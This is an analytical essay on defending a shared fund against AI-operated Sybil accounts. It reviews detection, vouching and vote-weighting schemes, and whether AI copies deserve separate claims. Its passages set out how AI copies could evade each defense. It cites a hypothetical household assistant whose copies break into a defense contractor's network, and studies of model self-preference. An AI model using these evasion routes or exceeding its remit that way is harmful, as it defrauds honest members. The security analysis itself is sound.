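Refusals can also be evidence about the people who make them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, call a member "resistant" if that member refuses every request from a fake. If Ana is honest and resistant, everyone whose request she has accepted must be real. If Ben is one of those people and is also resistant, everyone whose request he has accepted must be real too, and so on from friend to friend.

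A site can test members by sending them requests from a dummy account. It can't bother everyone, so Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan assume a fixed number of tests. Choosing whom to test so as to confirm as many honest people as possible is computationally hard, but a simple method that picks promising members one by one worked well in their experiments. They also treat requests accepted by non-resistant members as possible attack edges, which a detection program can remove or give less weight. These steps notably improved three existing detection methods in tests on real social networks with simulated attacks.

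One mistake can still let in many copies. Suppose Ana refuses the dummy but has accepted a copy that she has talked with for months. The method concludes that the copy is real. If the site then tests the copy, the copy can refuse the dummy too, and every copy whose request it has accepted will also count as real. All 10,000 could get in this way. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan acknowledge that attackers might program fakes to refuse test requests, but their method doesn't account for this.

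Most people also fall somewhere between fully resistant and fully gullible. Someone who accepts one in five requests from copies will pass a single test 80% of the time. If ten copies then ask, this person has an 89% chance of accepting at least one. A more realistic test would need a dummy as patient and friendly as the copies, so the site would have to deceive its own members for months.

### Certifying only the core

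Schonebeck and colleagues' method certifies only people in the well-connected core of the network. It relies on the assumption that fakes win over only gullible people who are scattered at random.

Their model places each person at a point in a space, where distance represents differences in things like location, income, education and political beliefs. People who are close together have at least a certain chance of being friends. The core is a connected region in which everyone has enough other people nearby. A copy whose friends are scattered across the network has no clear position in this space, however many friends it has.

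A simplified example shows why the number of people nearby matters. Suppose a circle has 50 similar people, each of whom is friends with about half the others. Suppose also that one in five would accept a friend request from a copy, close to the share who accepted the socialbots' first requests. A copy can then make about ten friends in the circle, while a real member has about 25. If certification requires 17 friends in the circle, about 99% of real members qualify and a copy usually doesn't.

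By chance, however, about 1.4% of such circles contain 17 or more gullible people. Gullible people accept every copy, so all 10,000 copies could qualify in any one of those circles. In a circle of 200 with the same proportions and a threshold of 68 friends, the chance falls below one in 100,000. Certification is therefore safest in large, dense circles, but many people don't belong to one. Schonebeck and colleagues cite research showing that most Twitter users had only a few friends, and that spammers looked the same.

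Copies would do best to attack the assumption that gullible people are scattered at random and that nobody else can be won over. A copy that has befriended ten members of a circle has friends in common with most of the others. A socialbot's request was accepted by 80% of the people who had many friends in common with it. In the circle of 50, a copy needs only seven more friends after its first ten.

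### A white-list for each member

Another way to promise less is to give each member a personal white-list. Alvisi and colleagues do this with personalised PageRank, in which the random walk always restarts at the list's owner, here Ana. They divide each member's score by that member's number of friends, as SybilRank does, and rank the members by the result. Ana trusts those at the top of the list.

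This method needs fast mixing only within Ana's own community. Alvisi and colleagues prove that if a random walk mixes in *τ* steps within a community of *s* people, and far fewer than *s*/*τ* links lead out of it, then for almost every member, almost all of the first *s* places on the list go to other members. The computing time depends on the length of the list rather than the size of the network, so a small community can use the method inside a very large network.

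On the Facebook graph, the white-lists tolerated about five times as many attack edges as SybilLimit, and the site didn't have to remove members with few friends first. In another simulation with 10,000 fakes and 50,000 attack edges, the rankings were almost perfect, while SybilLimit, SybilGuard and GateKeeper did worse. But the attack edges in that simulation came from turning real accounts into fakes, roughly 2,000 judging by the average number of friends, and the remaining fakes had no human friends. When every fake had human friends, as on RenRen, personalised PageRank did worse than random guessing.

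The limit on outside links is also tight. If a community has 500 members and a random walk mixes in ten steps, it must have well under 50 links leading out. Friendships with people elsewhere also count toward this limit, so a few dozen friendships with copies could void the guarantee.

White-lists at least keep some of the damage local. If Ella befriends several copies, they will probably appear on her list but may not appear on the list of someone far from her in the graph. That helps people deciding whose reviews to read. But the fund needs one list for everybody, and Alvisi and colleagues warn that when personal lists are merged, members close to copies may give them such high scores that the copies reach the top of the combined list.

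### Spending a budget of checks

The fund could also use the graph to choose which accounts to inspect directly. In *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can add as many fake accounts as there are real ones and link them to each other in any pattern. At most *b* real people can befriend fakes, but each can befriend any number of them. If Alice has five AI friends run by one operator, she creates five attack edges but counts only once toward *b*.

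The method chooses which accounts to check, and each check is assumed to be correct. If fakes make up a sizeable share of the network, the method can find all but a fraction *ε* of them with roughly *b*/*ε* checks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose 1,000 copies have befriended 50 of the fund's 1,000 people, and the fund is willing to miss a tenth of the copies. That suggests about 500 checks, instead of checking all 2,000 accounts.

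This works only if, for every large group of real people, *b* is far smaller than the number of outsiders who have a friend in the group. Otherwise, the copies could look like an ordinary community with few outside friends.

Bressan and colleagues' theorem makes this condition extremely strict. If the method may misjudge a tenth of all accounts, *b* can be at most about a millionth of that count, because the limit depends on the sixth power of the error. Logarithmic factors reduce it further. In a network of a million people, the count can't exceed a million, so unless the theorem's unspecified constant is large, its guarantee covers hardly any human friendships, and certainly not 50 in a fund of 1,000. The method might do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

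The checks also have to be reliable. Bressan and colleagues suggest observing how an account behaves, but volunteers who texted an AI for a week mostly took it for a person. Since the method needs relatively few checks, the fund could use slower, more reliable ones, such as passport checks or in-person interviews. At an hour each, 500 interviews would take one employee about three months.

### Making people answer for their vouches

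Ella would probably think harder before vouching if she had something to lose. Ehud Shapiro, Nimrod Talmon and Gal Shahaf proposed a web of trust built on mutual sureties, in which two people each pledge that the other's identity is genuine. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of proof-of-personhood systems, describes these surety graphs as one way to correct weaknesses in the web of trust.

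The fund could give such a pledge some force by expelling anyone who vouches for a false identity. Ella would lose her payments and perhaps years of good standing. An operator who built 10,000 accounts at once would lose one copy's account, a loss of $6.67 on the earlier estimate. An operator with spare accounts also wouldn't have to wait for a replacement.

Making the penalty permanent wouldn't help much. Prost mentions "soulbound" tokens, which record an identity's commitments and credentials and can't be transferred. A bad record would stay with the account that earned it, but the operator could abandon that account and use another.

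The fund could extend the penalty to whoever vouched for the voucher, continuing up the chain until it reached a person. This would deter copies only indirectly, by making people more reluctant to vouch. If fear of a penalty halved the share of people who agreed to vouch, each copy would have to ask twice as many people, but so would honest newcomers.

Deposits are different, because replacing a copy doesn't get the money back. Suppose each voucher puts up a deposit *D* for every newcomer and loses it if the fund catches the newcomer as a copy. If a copy collects *V* before the fund checks it, and the fund catches a share *d* of copies, the operator loses money on average when

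$$dD>V$$

With no copies, each of the fund's 1,000 members receives $110 per payout, or $1,320 a year if payouts are monthly. The first copy to join would receive almost as much. If the fund checks once a year and catches one copy in ten, it needs a deposit of about $13,200, equal to ten years of a member's payouts, to make that copy unprofitable. With a $1,200 deposit, copies would stay profitable until about 10,000 had joined, when each one's annual share would fall to $120, its expected yearly loss from being caught.

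If the fund caught half the copies, $2,640 would be enough. Deposits therefore work well only when the fund can already detect copies reliably, which vouching was supposed to help it do. Deposits also protect the fund only if the operator puts up the money, because a copy that persuaded Ella to vouch for it would be risking her deposit.

Mistakes would be expensive for honest members. If the fund wrongly judged one real newcomer in a hundred to be a copy, a member who put down $13,200 to vouch for a real newcomer would lose an average of $132. Copies could deliberately cause such mistakes by accusing real people, and if members decided the cases by vote, the copies could vote too.

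### What each remedy costs honest people

| Remedy | What copies would need to get past it | Honest people it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls and a limit of 30 friends | Many conversations, spread over many people | People whose friends have no places left |
| Gatherings at the same hour | A human stand-in for each copy | People who can't travel or attend |
| Personhood credentials | A careless issuer, or people who lend their credentials | People whom no accepted issuer will certify |
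| Acceptance-rate check | Links to other copies, or people who accept readily | Newcomers who have to ask strangers |
| Tests with dummy requests | One friend who refuses the dummy but accepts a copy | People whose only friends accept requests freely |
| Certifying the core | Many friends in one circle | People with few or scattered friends |
| Personal white-lists | Friends in or near the member's community | People in other communities |
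| Budget of checks | Enough human friends, or a way to pass the check | People in poorly connected groups |
| Loss of standing | Spare accounts | Newcomers for whom nobody will take the risk |
| Deposits | Money, or people willing to risk theirs | People without a backer who can afford it |

Someone who has just moved to a country where they know nobody would struggle with most of these remedies, while a patient AI copy with friends in one circle could get past several of them. Using several defenses together, as Alvisi and colleagues recommend, would make an attack harder, but much of the extra burden would fall on newcomers.

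Gatherings and personhood credentials limit the number of AI copies most firmly, because each additional copy needs another person to attend for it or lend it a credential. Both methods count people instead of friendships, so they can't admit an AI agent that openly applies as itself.

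## Whether copies count as one participant or many

An AI copy might apply to the fund openly as an AI and give its operator's name. SybilGuard has no category for this applicant, because it divides users into honest people with one identity each and attackers with many. That division works well enough if copies are only tools for cheating, but if a copy might be a mind with interests of its own, the fund has to decide what a vouch for it should certify.

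### Four things a vouch might mean

Imagine that Ella has learned that her chat companion is an AI and still wants to vouch for it. The companion has kept every promise it made to her, and it remembers conversations that no other copy took part in. Its operator runs 9,999 other copies and can change their instructions at any time. Whether Ella's vouch is true depends on what the fund takes it to mean:

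| What the vouch might assert | Is it true of the companion? | Can Ella tell? |
|---|---|---|
| It is human | No | Yes, because it told her |
| It is trustworthy | Yes, so far | Yes, from its conduct towards her |
| It is a distinct mind | That depends on what makes minds distinct | Only in part, from its memories |
| It is under separate control | No | No, because she can't see the operator's other accounts |

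When Ella vouches for her companion, she means that it is trustworthy. If the fund records her vouch as proof that her companion is a separate human member, the record is false even though Ella told the truth.

People can fail these tests too. If Omar opens two accounts, a friend who vouches for the second one is right that its holder is human and may be right that he is trustworthy, but Omar controls both accounts.

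Friends are poor judges of whether an account is separately controlled, because they would have to know that its owner has no other accounts. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* describes signatures in a web of trust as proof of personhood, but *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* explains why they can't show that someone has only one identity. People who have heard Omar play the piano can vouch that he plays, but colleagues who haven't can't vouch that he doesn't, since there may be no piano at work. Similarly, his friends may never come across his second account. The paper adds that people have ordinary reasons to show different sides of themselves to different groups, which it treats as a basic part of privacy.

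A register can certify who controls an AI better than a friend can. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an AI's actions and the human behind them "thin" identity. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a similar link for websites, with a person vouching for each program that visits. A national issuer would keep the person's sensitive details, and each site would accept only a limited number of tokens from each person per period. Without that limit, the proof would be worthless because one person could vouch for any number of programs.

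With a register of operators, the fund could count all 10,000 copies as one participant. That would deal with the operator's influence, but it wouldn't settle whether the copies themselves are owed anything.

### Whether each copy has its own claim

The case for giving every copy a full claim starts from the possibility of conscious digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses two principles of non-discrimination. Under these principles, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. So being made by copying wouldn't make a conscious copy matter less.

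In the later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman go further and suggest that running a program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. If experience gives a being its claim, 10,000 identical conscious copies have 10,000 claims. Bostrom and Shulman make the suggestion tentatively and don't think it is obvious whether present AIs are conscious at all.

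Others might say that copies share one claim because they share an origin. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running in a second place. In their later work, they compare copies to stages of one life. We hold people responsible for what they did ten years ago, and two copies made this morning may be more alike than a person and their younger self. Related copies might therefore share some rights and responsibilities, such as a reputation.

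Another reason to count copies together is that they may want the same things. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. In one version, everyone blames Anna for whatever either twin does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to her sister. Punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. In the other version, each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, so the law can deter them only by punishing both, as if they were one agent.

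On this view, the fund should penalize copies that share a single goal as one agent, because expelling one copy does little harm to that goal. But this argument is about deterrence, and it doesn't show that the copies should share one payment. If every copy had its own interest in continuing to run, 10,000 copies would need 10,000 times as much computing power as one, even if they always voted the same way.

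It may also be hard to tell where one agent ends and the next begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model, send out dozens of smaller agents and work with the system that runs the house. Months later, the owner learns that the group broke into a defense contractor's network, and nobody can say how many AIs were involved.

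Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans own and AIs run. Only AIs with the company's digital certificate could act for it. The managing AIs would have good reason to give full powers only to AIs that shared their goals, since others might spend the company's money on other goals. Companies that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt, and each surviving company should behave like one agent, however many copies worked inside it.

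The fund could then count A-corps without examining any minds. But the scheme relies on the company's money to keep its AIs together. If the fund paid each A-corp an equal share, the AIs would have a reason to split up, because an A-corp that divided into a thousand smaller ones would collect a thousand shares. The fund would have to limit the number of A-corps per human owner, so it would need to count people again.

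A compromise would be to treat copies more like separate participants as they become less alike. The closest published proposal, which concerns humans, is in *Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022). It suggests that immigrants and adolescents could begin with credentials that group them with their families or local communities, then gain votes in wider networks as they join more varied groups.

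Applied to AI, this would give two new copies one shared vote at first. If one then spent a year keeping a bakery's accounts while the other talked to Ella, each would move towards a vote of its own. But an operator can make copies diverge on purpose. If ten thousand copies each spent a year with different people, they would have different memories and friends, so they could all earn nearly full votes. An operator could also take away a copy's vote by erasing what it had learned.

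### When voters can be made at will

If each copy counts as a full participant, whoever can pay for the most computers can create the most voters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this problem follows from principles most people already accept, including political equality and the freedom to have children. Digital minds that multiplied quickly could become an enormous majority and take control of taxes, benefits and property law.

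Equal payments would also become too small for a human to live on if digital minds had the same right to a basic income. Spending the money where it does the most good could be worse for humans, because the money needed to keep one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

Shulman and Bostrom test possible remedies by asking whether we would accept them for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably require permits, or a deposit large enough to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require them to share one vote with their duplicates. Restrictions that would be fair to humans with these abilities could also be fair to digital minds.

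Bostrom and Shulman later argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if those copies have the same moral status as everybody else.

Sharing a vote works well when a mind chooses to duplicate itself, but badly when an operator makes that choice. If an AI with a vote opposed its operator's plans, the operator could make 99 copies of it, give them new instructions, and leave the original with a hundredth of a vote. The fund could prevent this by making the operator, instead of the AI, share a vote with the copies. But then any vote a copy had would come from the operator.

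A secret ballot wouldn't make such a copy independent either. It protects employees because their employer can't see how they voted, but an operator may be able to read a copy's memory and rewrite its instructions before the vote.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a published reply to Shulman and Bostrom, objects that they conflate the number of digital minds with each mind's capacity for well-being. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as an individual that gets more well-being out of resources than any human could. One of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could greatly outnumber us, but large numbers don't make any single mind better at turning resources into well-being.

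The objection is fair, but the voting problem remains because it comes entirely from the number of copies. The copies would outvote the people even if no copy's claim were stronger than Ella's, and limiting how much any one member's interests can count wouldn't prevent this.

The fund could avoid counting copies by reserving a share of its money for people. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one possible minimum, that existing humanity keep a significant fraction, such as 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth. If the fund reserved 10% of its $110,000, each of the 1,000 people would receive $11 however many copies joined. If the fund were instead split equally among the people and a million copies, each person would receive about 11 cents.

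For this, a vouch would only have to certify that a member is human. The fund would still have to justify treating humans differently. Shulman and Bostrom think protecting existing people can be a defensible compromise, but they warn that past societies justified oppression with similar arguments for special privileges.

### How alike copies act

Several of these proposals depend on how similarly copies behave. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested one kind of similarity in 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Each query in the main experiments started a new session with no memory of the others, so it was much like asking a separate copy.

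In the basic test, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write the name of one of two AI models after each. In its public chat interface, GPT-4o favored its own name over Gemini's in 98% of answers and over Claude's in 90%. Through the developer API, where it was not told which model it was, the figures were 53% and 51%, about chance level.

The researchers then added one line to tell GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and the preference returned, at 94% over Gemini and 91% over Claude. When they instead told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it favored that name in more than 99% of its answers.

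The preference also affected practical judgements. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another, and security software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. Across 11,520 queries, they favored the option that matched their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. The differences in ratings were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced them.

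So copies with the same assigned identity can share a bias without communicating. If 100 copies voted on whether to admit an applicant who had praised their model, their votes wouldn't be independent. But the bias comes partly from their instructions. An operator could tell half the copies that they were a rival model, and the two halves might then disagree. The fund therefore can't predict an account's vote just from knowing which model it runs on. Lehr and colleagues studied opinions about AI models and the companies behind them, so their results don't show how often copies would agree about the fund's rules.

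Copies can also act together. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that copies coordinated more when there were more of them, and that copies of different models formed separate communities.

### Giving less weight to members who are alike

If copies are neither fully separate nor fully the same, the fund could admit them all and give less weight to closely connected ones. Ohlhaver and colleagues propose this in *Decentralized Society*. Each account would publicly hold soulbound tokens for its memberships and jobs, and nobody would have to prove they had only one account. If many supporters of a proposal held the same tokens, their votes would count for less, because the accounts might all belong to one attacker, or their holders might share a bias or be making the same mistake.

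The simplest version, called clustering, adds up a group's voting credits and takes the square root. Suppose 100 people with no ties to each other and 100 copies that all hold a token from the same operator have one credit each. The people get 100 votes in total and the copies get √100, or ten, so the copies have 9% of the vote instead of half.

The discount slows the growth of the copies' power but does not cap it. Ten thousand copies would have 100 votes, and a million would have 1,000, as many votes as all the people in the fund combined. At the earlier estimate of $6.67 per copy, a million copies would cost about $6.7 million.

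*Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) describes an ideal much like this, in which having *N* identities costs *N*². Under clustering, someone would need *N*² copies to have the influence of *N* people. The essay argues for this over strictly enforcing one identity per person, which it says can compromise people's privacy, expose them to coercion and wrongly exclude them.

Ohlhaver and colleagues developed their formulas for quadratic funding, a method of adding public money to private donations. If donors give amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, the public match is proportional to

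$$\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2-\sum_i c_i$$

A hundred unconnected people who each give $1 attract $9,900 in matching funds (before any adjustment to fit the budget), while one person who gives $100 attracts nothing. Clustering treats connected donors as one, so 100 connected copies that each give $1 also attract nothing.

These figures depend on the tokens revealing which copies belong together:

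| What the tokens show about the 100 copies | Their votes | Public match if each gives $1 |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 10 | $0 |
| Ten separate groups of ten | 32 | $900 |
| No connections | 100 | $9,900 |

The operator therefore gains by hiding the connections. Ohlhaver and colleagues acknowledge that account holders may avoid tokens that would reduce their influence, and call this a significant problem. Among other measures, they suggest encouraging whistleblowers. That might break up a conspiracy of people, any of whom could betray the rest, but copies that follow one operator's instructions are less likely to inform on each other.

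Copies could also get around the discount while leaving their shared token in plain view. In the version of clustering for people with several memberships, each member's credit is split equally among their groups, and the formula takes a square root for each group. Suppose each of the 100 copies keeps the shared token and joins one other group in which nobody else is voting. Half of every credit goes to the shared group and half to the copy's own group, so the copies have

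$$\sqrt{50}+100\sqrt{0.5}\approx 78\text{ votes}$$

instead of ten. A single copy could do the same. If it joined 100 groups with no other voters, it would have ten votes by itself. Ohlhaver and colleagues offer the formula as a first attempt that "doubtless has vulnerabilities". This one would also affect any rule that gave copies more votes as they joined different groups, because an operator can found as many groups as it likes.

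Another version, called pairwise matching, ignores tokens and looks at what members fund together. If two members each give *x* to a project, and their joint donations across all projects add up to *T*, that project's match from the pair is

$$\frac{2Mx}{M+T}$$

where *M* is a limit that the organizers choose. The more often two members support the same projects, the less each further donation attracts.

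If 100 copies each gave $1 to each of 100 projects, ordinary quadratic funding would add $990,000. Pairwise matching with *M* set at $1 would add about $9,800, and at most $9,900 however many projects the copies funded. Hiding their connections wouldn't help, because the copies can't collect the matching money without donating to the same projects.

More copies would help, though, because the limit applies to each pair. Ten thousand copies form about 50 million pairs, while 1,000 people form about 500,000. If every pair reached its limit and the two groups shared a fixed budget, the copies would receive 99% of it.

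Both versions also penalize people who simply agree. If 100 people in a village want a clinic, work for the same employer, and hold only that employer's token, clustering gives them ten votes in total and no public match for donations of $1 each, as it did for the 100 copies. Pairwise matching would also treat them like the copies if they supported the same 100 projects.

No formula can separate the two cases by their pattern of agreement alone. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) note in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that natural and planned cooperation look the same mathematically. They also found that neither clustering nor pairwise matching met their definition of resistance to collusion. Their replacement, Connection-Oriented Cluster Match, meets several such definitions, but it too is meant to give more money to projects with diverse supporters.

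Favoring diverse support makes sense when a community wants to know which projects would benefit many kinds of people. It is much harder to justify for basic votes or equal payments, since knowing each other doesn't reduce the villagers' need for money. A vouching defense might also reject some villagers because too few of their friendships lead outside the village, and a correlation discount would then shrink the votes of those who got in.
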